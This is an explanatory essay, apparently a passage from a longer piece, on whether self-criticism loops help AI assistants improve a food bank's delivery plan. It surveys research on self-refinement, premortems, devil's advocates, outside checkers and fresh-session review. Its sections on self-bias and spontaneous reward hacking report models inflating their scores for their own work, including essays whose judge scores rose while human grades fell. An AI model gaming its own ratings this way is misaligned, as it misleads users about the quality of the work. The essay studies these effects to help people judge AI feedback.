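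Two instructions borrowed from research on people helped models find the hidden rule. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick one property of its last three numbers and make a set with the opposite property. "Dual goal" tells it to look for the hidden rule and its complement at the same time. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Results for the other five were mixed. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on examples of thinking in opposites also made it better at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, with up to five retries, its score rose from 33% to 60%.

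The percentages do not apply to the food bank, because planning provides no yes-or-no answer after each question, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Jhaveri and colleagues list planning among the tasks that still need study. But the instruction is easy to try. Clients stay at home under the plan, so an assistant told to consider the opposite would have to think about what happens when they come to the hall. It might then think of the staff who notice that someone looks ill.

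The coordinator could also ask several models, which helps more if they have different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to open-ended requests. It compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. These figures are weaker evidence of shared ideas than they seem, because answers to the same request score high even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), pairs in which one answer compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief still score 0.70 to 0.72.

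*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) made a better comparison, between the differences across 18 models and the differences across one model's repeated answers. The average embedding distance between two answers was 0.10 within a model, 0.18 between models and 0.90 for random pairs. Asking a second model therefore adds more variety than asking the first one again, but not a great deal.

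Peer reviews resemble objections more closely than metaphors do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human reviews of the same 60 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The AI reviews were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.88 against 0.81 for the human reviews, and the gap was wider for the weaknesses and questions alone. Claude's most common phrase, "how does the method handle", appeared in reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no phrase in the human reviews reached 1%. An AI review could include that question even if the model had found no particular fault in the method.

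The study by Kim and colleagues is stronger evidence because it matched individual criticisms by substance, whereas embeddings also reflect wording. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, about as many as a second human did. Three AI reviewers, each running on a different company's model, together raised 46%. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising any given point, the three would have raised about 61%.

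The AI reviewers also made criticisms that no human reviewer had raised. These made up 26% of their total, and the scientists who rated them judged 82% of them correct, although they were less often highly significant than the criticisms people had also made. The AI reviewers were good at laborious checks, such as reading the code submitted with a paper. Their most common weakness was not knowing what a field considers normal. One criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details that, according to the expert who rated the review, CERN keeps internal and does not expect authors to publish. An assistant could similarly take up the coordinator's afternoon with a risk that every food bank accepts.

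AI reviews seem to cover more partly because they are longer. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews, but its lead in coverage mostly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. GPT raised 46% of the essential concerns in the human reviews and only 12% of the minor ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers shared several major themes, though human reviewers complained particularly often that papers didn't analyze computing costs.

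Reviewers of a scientific paper have far more to work with than the food bank's assistant does. The assistant has general information about charities, but its only information about this hall and these clients is what the coordinator has typed or attached.

### Premortems, devil's advocates and sincere dissent

The leader begins psychologist Gary Klein's premortem by telling the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, and they then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are recorded. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* cites 1989 research for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants in the original study gave about 30% more reasons, and that the study did not assess the quality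 of those reasons.

Collins also describes an experiment that did assess quality. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams drawn from 101 programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel judged the lists. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the serious surprises that planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario. This is unusually direct evidence about coverage, because the panel knew some of the risks the teams could have found.

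A premortem also affects confidence in a plan. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. But when the students went on to write solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, so writing solutions may remove some of the doubt that a premortem creates.

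A coordinator can hold a premortem with an assistant, but should probably write their own list of reasons the plan could fail before asking for the assistant's. In Klein's method, participants work alone first. Someone who starts by reading 20 reasons from a model may only add to that list.

A devil's advocate argues against a proposal because somebody has assigned them the role. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this with sincere disagreement in an experiment she recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants at separate computers discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive, and all of them favoured a low sum. The experimenters scripted the messages that each participant saw from the others. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high sum with apparent conviction, while in other groups that person made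 the same arguments after the experimenter had openly asked them to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own afterwards and considered both sides, whereas those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in support of their original view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) asked groups to solve a management problem. Participants produced more and better solutions after sincere dissent than after any of three kinds of devil's advocacy, including one in which everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they have no chance of changing that person's mind.

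The critic in these experiments followed a script, so the experiments measured only what the listeners thought of for themselves. The results are relevant to the coordinator's share of the search for objections. An assistant that criticises a plan on request is also playing a role, and the coordinator may respond by thinking of more reasons why the plan is fine. Assigned dissent can still be useful when people really disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. A devil's advocate made them less likely to persist with a losing choice when the members had started out with different preferences.

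Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested an AI critic on a task close to planning. They had 45 design students redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, some students reflected unaided, and others worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people affected. The rest received two rounds of four objections from an AI agent, each on behalf of a particular group, such as residents or city staff. Both the prompts and the agent led to more reconsideration and more improvements than unaided reflection. The agent introduced more conflicting perspectives than the prompts did, and the students who used it generated and discarded more ideas. The researchers counted changes and surveyed the students, so it is unclear whether the website would have been better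 for residents.

Sometimes a person in the room already knows the objection and keeps quiet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three seniors and one junior. When a model posted counterarguments of its own, the atmosphere and people's satisfaction improved. When it also presented the junior's private objections as its own, juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Juniors in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) had mixed reactions to an AI devil's advocate. One felt less alone in disagreeing, while another doubted it was worth the effort if the decision stayed the same. At the food bank, the people who see the clients every week may be volunteers with no say in the plan. Before showing them version 19, the coordinator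 could ask them, one at a time, what would go wrong if the queue closed.

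## Self-refinement: rising scores without better work

Once someone raises an objection, someone must judge whether the revised plan answers it. In the food bank's session, the assistant criticises the plan, rewrites it and, if the coordinator asks, gives an opinion on the new version. Researchers have studied a simpler form of this called self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output without a user. A coordinator can add facts and opinions, but by turn 35 most of the coordinator's messages amount to "anything else?", so the session closely resembles self-refinement.

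### The loop and its early promise

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives a task and writes a first answer.
2. The same model receives the task and the answer, and writes feedback, sometimes with a score.
3. It receives the task, the answer and the feedback, and writes a new answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, or until the model finds nothing more to change.

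Nobody trains the model between rounds or gives it new information, so any improvement has to come from the model detecting mistakes in its finished answer that it made while writing.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, credits Madaan and colleagues with formalising the loop in 2023 under the name Self-Refine. *Another Turn, Better Output?* puts the early gains over the models' first answers at 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task.

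Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several promising results of this kind depended heavily on how researchers had run the tests. Some experiments had used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model got the answer right. With that help, GPT-4's score on school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its score fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell whether their reasoning was correct.

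They found a different problem in a Self-Refine task that asks for a text containing a long list of given words. The feedback prompt had clearer instructions than the first prompt. In their rerun with the original prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the clearer instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and refinement lowered that to 75.1. Similarly, the coordinator may not mention until turn 10 that the hall has a single fridge. The next version will be better because the assistant now knows about the fridge, not because of the criticism.

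Newer models behave differently, but these results raised the question of how a model's rating of its own work changes while the work does not improve.

### A score that drifts away from the quality

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this with a quantity they call self-bias, the amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality. Over n outputs it is the average difference:

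self-bias = (1/n) × Σ (model's expected score for output i − true quality of output i)

If a model scores three of its own translations −2, 0 and −4, and a reliable grader scores them −10, −6 and −8, the differences are 8, 6 and 4 and the self-bias is 6. A negative self-bias would mean the model underrates its own translations.

They tested six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, on three tasks: translating into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing a text that uses about 30 given concepts, and solving competition maths problems. Translations started at 0 and lost one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to −25. Because human grading is expensive, they estimated true quality with an automatic measure that compares each translation with a reference version. Self-bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks.

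A graduate student marked errors by hand in 50 Yoruba-to-English examples, comparing translations from before refinement with those after ten rounds. The student found no measurable improvement, although GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. One grader and one language pair would be weak evidence alone, but the automatic measure showed the same pattern in all four languages.

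In one example, the reference translation describes "4-month-old mice" that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 first wrote of "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which gets the number, the animal and the direction of the change wrong. The human score and GPT-4's own score were both −11. The first rewrite called the rats "healthy", and the human score fell to −12 while GPT-4's rose to −10. The second called them "non-diabetic". The human score returned to −11, but GPT-4 gave itself 0, the score for a perfect translation. The rewrites had also changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", but the final version still said that four rats had developed diabetes.

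The rule for keeping rewrites contributes to this drift. Xu and colleagues kept a new version only if the model scored it higher than the previous one, so the recorded score could rise but never fall. Under that rule, even a fair judge's score for the final version would tend to be too high. If a first draft and ten rewrites are equally good, and the judge's scores are right on average but typically off by two points, the highest-scoring draft will be overrated by about three points, because the rule favours drafts that were scored too high by chance. In a related experiment without rewriting, the small model LLaMA2-7B chose the best of several translations it had written. Its self-bias was 8.75 with a single translation and 20.9 when it chose from 32. A coordinator who asks whether each new version is better, and keeps it if the answer is yes, is following the same rule.

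Style also affects self-bias. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase 100 translations from a separate system without trying to improve them. Quality fell, but self-bias rose for all three. Refinement also made the models' own translations more fluent and easier to understand, by another automatic measure. The trustees will probably find version 19 easier to read than version 1, which is a real benefit, but the added fluency may also make the plan look better thought out than it is.

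The loop did improve results in the task with the 30 concepts, where missing words are fairly easy to spot when most of them are missing. GPT-3.5 included all 30 in about 2% of its first texts and in about 20% by the fifth round, although its own estimate of its progress rose much faster.

GPT-4 could also repair the sentence about the mice when a program compared its translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of the errors, without supplying corrections. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. GPT-4 had been able to translate the sentence almost correctly all along, but it needed feedback that identified the mistake.

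### Essays and a shared history

Essays are more like plans than single sentences are, because they are longer and have no reference version. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model, the judge, scored the essay out of ten and gave advice, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. Both copies had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style.

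The researchers hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to grade the essays by that rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so a grader could not reward one merely for having changed.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both sets of scores kept rising. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. It usually appears when developers train a model against an imperfect score, but here it appeared within a conversation, without any training.

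Pan and colleagues also gave each copy either one or three earlier rounds of history. The gap between the judge and the human graders appeared when both copies had the same history, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the histories differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though 23 essays could be too few to detect a moderate gap. A copy of GPT-3.5 that scored each essay without any history stayed close to the human graders. The researchers suggest that an author and a judge built on the same model misread the rubric in the same way, and that sharing a history makes the misreading worse.

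The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose later and narrowed the gap. So the essays did improve, though later than the judge's scores implied.

The food bank's assistant writes and criticises in one conversation, so it has the same history in both roles, and after 40 turns that history is much longer than three rounds. Pan and colleagues' finding is therefore relevant to the session, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect there. The coordinator interrupts the loop with knowledge of the hall and the clients, and the quality of a personal essay, unlike the length of a delivery route, is partly a matter of taste.

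### Whether newer models still do this

Self-correction no longer generally makes reasoning worse. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gave five models one chance to revise their answers without outside help. Revision improved the models' combined results on every benchmark. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a long formula holds. These puzzles are hard to solve, but an answer is easy to check by substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on them, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%.

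In a varied set of reasoning tasks, revision raised scores more on the types of problem that were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Scores stayed the same or fell on problems that needed little reasoning and offered little to verify, such as recommending a film. In the word-association game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing.

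A broader study of smaller models found losses almost as often as gains. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, looked at 82 pairings of a model with a task, using 29 models that anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. Zhang explains part of this with an identity, where A is the share of first answers that are right, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils:

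change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones. But 89% of its first answers were right, so it spoiled more answers (159) than it corrected (122). At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of the first answers are right.

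Suppose, as an illustration, that the same rates held for the details of a plan. If 60 out of 100 details are right in version 1, a rewrite repairs 14 and spoils about three. If 95 are right by version 19, a rewrite repairs about two and spoils about five. A late round can therefore do harm even when an identical early round helped. Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their answers, and all five lowered accuracy on average. Accuracy fell least with a neutral request, and fell further the more forcefully the prompt told the model to change its answer.

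The best evidence on open-ended work comes from *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law essays and humanities questions. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged about ten items. Over five rounds of self-refinement, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 31.3%. Law was a partial exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points.

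The models could decide when to stop. On average they stopped around the third or fourth round, when more than two thirds of even the best model's answers still failed. This casts doubt on the claim in *Plan Refinement Loop*, a programmers' guide, that convergence after four or five rounds is a reliable sign of a solid plan.

The same models improved greatly when they were told what to look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate reached 75.8% when it received the checklist. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4% when the researchers told it after each round which items it had missed. These figures somewhat overstate the models' improvement, because the program that identified the missed items also did the final grading, and a model can fit its answer to a critic. In a test more relevant to a refinement session, the researchers revealed only half of the items, and models dealt with those but made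 little progress on the others. Similarly, a coordinator who complains about the booking form will probably get a better form, but the plan's other problems will remain.

*Another Turn, Better Output?* fits this pattern. Over 12 turns, vague requests to improve an answer soon stopped helping or made it less correct, while specific ones, such as asking for a more practical idea, moved the answer in the requested direction. The most alarming result was in coding, where Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90% of tests at the first turn in one condition, and the strongest models' pass rates often fell to almost zero by the fourth. This result deserves less weight because the models could no longer see the original task and may have lost track of what the code was for.

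In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents, which are programs that carry out whole scientific projects, reviewed and revised their own ideas, experiments and papers. Scores for ideas and experiments rose by two to three points on average for two of the agents, but revising papers tended to leave scores the same or lower them. The agents gave these scores themselves, so the gains could be real progress or the kind of drift that Xu and colleagues found. When the agents reviewed each other's papers, they differed mainly in how harsh they were overall and showed little sign of favouring their own work. A lenient judge still has self-bias under Xu and colleagues' definition, even if it is equally lenient to others.

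The older effects have therefore only partly persisted. Capable models now often improve answers that they can check, but on open-ended questions, frontier models from 2025 still gained very little from rereading their own work. It is unclear whether their scores for that work still rise when its quality doesn't, because none of these newer studies compares a model's own scores with human grades from round to round. The leading assistants of late 2026 are also newer than the models that Lee et al. and Stav et al. tested.

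### Gains from an outside checker

If finding the fault is the hard part, it makes sense to give that job to something more reliable. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had GPT-4's answers checked by short programs that can decide with certainty whether an answer is right. They used four kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Blocksworld involves planning how to move blocks from one arrangement to another, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the meaningful words replaced by unrelated ones.

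GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and the loop ended when the critic accepted an answer. The table gives the share of 100 problems solved under each arrangement. In the last column, GPT-4 received the original question each time, with no criticism or record of its earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or GPT-4 had tried 15 times.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as its own critic | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names first error | Fresh tries, no criticism |
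|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

The checker improved results on all four problems, whereas self-criticism helped only in Blocksworld. On three of the four, it made almost no difference whether the checker explained the error or just rejected the answer, and on two of those three, fresh attempts did about as well as criticism. Much of the gain came from having several attempts and a reliable way to recognise a good one. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first mistake raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, while listing every mistake raised it to 83%.

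GPT-4 was unexpectedly strict as a critic. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings, and the loop then replaced good answers with bad ones. It also rejected nearly all the correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. An assistant can therefore mislead a coordinator by praising a plan that hasn't improved or by finding fault with a part that was fine.

More recent work is more favorable to detailed feedback. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a checker that tests each plan against the problem's formal rules, translates any error into plain language and sends it back to the model, for up to five rounds. The checker also infers which goal the plan seems to pursue and reports any mismatch with the intended one. GPT-4o's success rate in Blocksworld rose from 35.5% to 69.5%, and the stronger DeepSeek-R1's rose from 43.3% to 65.5% in the Mystery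 version. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because a second comparison in the same paper puts GPT-4o's unaided score at 53.3%. The reported comparisons also don't include retrying without explanations, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the explanations. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* similarly argues that a checker for robot plans should explain why a plan is unsafe, because a bare rejection gives no guidance on how to fix it.

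Outside information is less useful if the model still has to judge what it means. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Haiku 4.5 try Blocksworld moves one at a time in a simulator that showed the result of each. The model solved 68 of 102 problems. When it wrote whole plans and started over whenever a checker rejected one, it solved 65, using less than a fifth as many tokens per solution. Each method was run only once per problem, so a difference of three could be luck. With the simulator, the model also gave up on six problems it judged impossible, though it solved four of them when writing whole plans. The researchers contrast this with programming, where error messages and failed tests clearly show a model that something is wrong.

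*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, makes the more general point that a loop can get no better than the signal that replaces human judgement.

### Which parts of a plan have a checker

Some of the food bank's plan is similar to graph colouring. No driver can cover two routes at the same hour, every booked client must have a slot, no van can carry more than its limit, and the total cost must not exceed the grant. A spreadsheet can check all of this. The coordinator could ask for 15 rotas, each in a new chat, use the spreadsheet to reject those with clashes, and choose from the rest without asking the assistant's opinion of any of them.

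But a spreadsheet can reliably check a rota only against the facts that somebody typed into it. The rules of Blocksworld are complete, so a plan that passes will work. A rota can pass and still fail because a driver has moved away or the bridge on the northern route closes at four. Mapping software can estimate driving times, but not how long an elderly client takes to reach the door.

Other parts of the plan need a check outside the conversation, such as a thermometer reading for the milk or a letter from the insurer about volunteers' cars. These checks are slower than another round of criticism, so the coordinator may be tempted to accept the assistant's assurance instead. More rounds can't replace them because, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* points out, a model's feedback on its own work cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks.

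Before the session starts, the coordinator can also make more of the plan checkable by writing down what it has to achieve. "Clients without phones can book" is vague, but a volunteer with the client list can verify in an hour that "every client on the current list has a named way to book". The RefineBench results suggest that an assistant will work towards such conditions much more effectively than towards a request for improvement.

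The trustees cannot learn from a spreadsheet whether clients would rather queue, whether volunteers will still be driving in February, or whether a lonely client will miss the hall. They could eventually learn some of this from a small trial. Until then, someone has to judge the plan's answers to these objections. If the only judge is the assistant that wrote them, its growing approval is poor evidence that the answers have improved.

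## Reviewing in the same conversation and in a fresh one

The coordinator can ask for that judgement in the conversation that produced the plan, or paste version 19 into a new chat and ask there. In this second option, a fresh-session review, the model sees the finished plan but not the 40 turns that led to it. The Vanderbilt law lab recommends fresh-session review, which takes only a few minutes. How much it helps depends on why an assistant judges its own plan too leniently.

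### Style, authorship and place in the conversation

An assistant reviewing its own plan may prefer its own writing style, respond to being told that it wrote the plan, or judge the plan more kindly because it appears in one of the assistant's earlier turns, even if nobody mentions who wrote it. These effects are easy to confuse but need different remedies. Starting a new chat with the same model doesn't address the style preference, because the plan's wording stays the same. The coordinator can avoid the effect of stated authorship by not mentioning who wrote the plan, but only moving the plan out of the conversation stops it from appearing in the assistant's own turn.

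Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping the text fixed and changing how they presented it. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it. In their test of code correctness, a model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) to solve a real problem from an open-source project, and the project's tests showed whether the patch worked. The model also rated the patch's correctness out of ten, either in the same reply, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message.

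They measured the quality of the ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for uninformative ratings and 1 when every working patch is rated above every failing one. Adding one point to every rating would leave the AUROC unchanged, so a fall in it means that the model has become worse at telling working patches from failing ones, not just more generous.

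When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 in the same reply as the patch. Ratings in the same conversation therefore put the failing patch above the working one in about 8 to 11 of 100 pairs, compared with one in a new conversation. This happened because GPT-5's ratings rose more for its failing patches than for its working ones. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, as if it had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the drop depended on the model rating its own work as well as on the format.

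Telling models who wrote a patch made little difference to their ratings. In a related test, Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new conversation. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote it. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other. Changing how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated insecure code also had no consistent effect on the bias.

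All ten models in the study showed self-attribution bias in some tasks but not all. The study did not cover conversations with many turns, however, and a food bank's plan has no test suite. An AUROC of 0.89 is still quite good. The result is a reason to expect weaker judgement from the assistant in the original chat, but not a reason to ignore its objections.

It also complicates testing the assistant with a planted fault. The assistant may report a clash that the coordinator wrote into the rota but still overlook one that it introduced itself.

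### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user's mistake but not the one in its own reply.

Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and calculates it from how often the model still reaches the right answer:

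blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80 out of 100 errors in a user's message but from only 28 of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. A model with a blind spot corrects the mistake when it appears to be someone else's, so it has the knowledge to correct it.

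Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show an author noticing a mistake. Training a small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Models trained to reason before answering had little or no blind spot, so 64.5% is probably a poor estimate for the leading assistants of late 2026.

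This result and the finding that reasoning does not remove self-attribution bias can both hold, because the experiments measured different things. Tsui tested whether models notice an error while continuing an answer, without being asked to check it. Khullar and colleagues asked models for a verdict on finished work, which is closer to what the coordinator does.

Tsui's errors were also planted. When Tsui took real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught these when the mistakes were their own, but didn't. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or failed to use what they knew. If the same holds for plans, pasting version 19 into a new chat will expose some of the assistant's own mistakes, but probably not most of them.

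### An experiment with fresh-session review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) directly compared reviewing in the same conversation with reviewing in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text then received five planted errors, 150 in total. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays, and another credited a technology to the wrong company. Claude then reviewed every text three times under each of four conditions.

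Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer who complains about everything has high recall and low precision, while one who reports only one error they are sure of has the opposite. Both get a low F1. The table shows averages over the individual reviews.

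| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | Text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for several comparisons). It did not clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), although the first version of the paper had reported that it did. While rechecking the records, Song found that 92% of the findings in one of the three single-review runs appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced these findings and excluded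 the run. Its F1 was only 19.4%, so including it would have made the fresh session look significantly better.

Results also varied a lot from run to run. The fresh session's F1 was 37.2% in the first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third, when it was level with a second review in the same session. Language is another problem, because the fresh reviews were in English and the same-session reviews in Korean, and the program that matched findings to errors compared them with Korean descriptions. The study also had a single author and used one model, and no raw output from the reviews survives. It is useful evidence but doesn't settle how much a fresh session helps.

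In Song's experiment, asking for a second review in the same chat did not produce a better review than asking once, and a smaller share of the findings matched planted errors. This is the result that held up, and it is also the closest to a refinement session, in which the coordinator keeps asking for more criticism in the same chat. If the coordinator wants another round of criticism, a new chat is probably better.

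Detection was poor everywhere. The fresh reviewers found 48% of the factual errors, 19% of the important omissions, and 13% of the errors that would cause trouble in the text's intended setting. An objection to the food bank's plan is more likely to concern an omission or a local difficulty than a wrong date. The fresh reviewers found 40% of the critical errors, which happens to match the detection rate in the earlier worked example, but that example assumed no false alarms. Song's fresh reviewers averaged 4.5 findings per text, of which 3.1 matched no planted error, though some of those may have been real faults.

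### What the fresh reviewer does not know

A fresh reviewer doesn't know the constraints and reasons behind the plan. It may recommend a second fridge for a hall with no room for one, or suggest keeping the queue open when the lease is about to end. The coordinator then has to separate new objections from those the planning session already dealt with, and may lose patience and dismiss them all.

Some of these mistaken objections are still useful because they expose gaps in the written plan. If the reviewer asks why the queue has to close, the plan may not explain it, and the trustees will be reading the same document. Adding a sentence about the lease could answer the objection without any change to the scheme itself.

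The experiments provide little evidence that reviewers do better when they know what the user originally asked for. Fresh reviewers who saw the request scored lower than those who did not, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.057). *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the same 30 texts to three models from other companies. Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance.

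A delivery plan depends much more on facts outside the document than a tutorial does, whose contradictions a reviewer can often spot without knowing why someone wanted it. A sensible compromise would be to give the fresh reviewer the plan and a short list of facts, such as the number of clients, the size of the fridge and the date the lease ends, but not the earlier objections or the replies to them. Nobody appears to have tested this on plans. The coordinator could also ask for a review without the list, then another with it in a separate chat.

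A new chat also lets the user set a narrower task. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, explains why a model can find errors in its own output without being changed. When checking, it can compare several attempts, concentrate on particular claims, look up sources, and follow written checks based on past failures. The coordinator could ask a new chat only whether the drivers can cover the routes at the stated times, and attach the driving times from a map.

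### Mistakes that follow the model into a new chat

A new chat removes the earlier conversation but still uses the same model. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested how much using the same model matters, with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had given them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the others'. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how plausible each model's mistakes were, the odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for the model's own errors. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

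Hiding the proposed answer did not solve the problem. When a model retried a question it had gotten wrong, without seeing its first answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the mistake or were compatible with it. The model had presumably misread the image the same way both times. An assistant that wrongly believes volunteers' ordinary car insurance covers deliveries will probably still believe it in a new chat.

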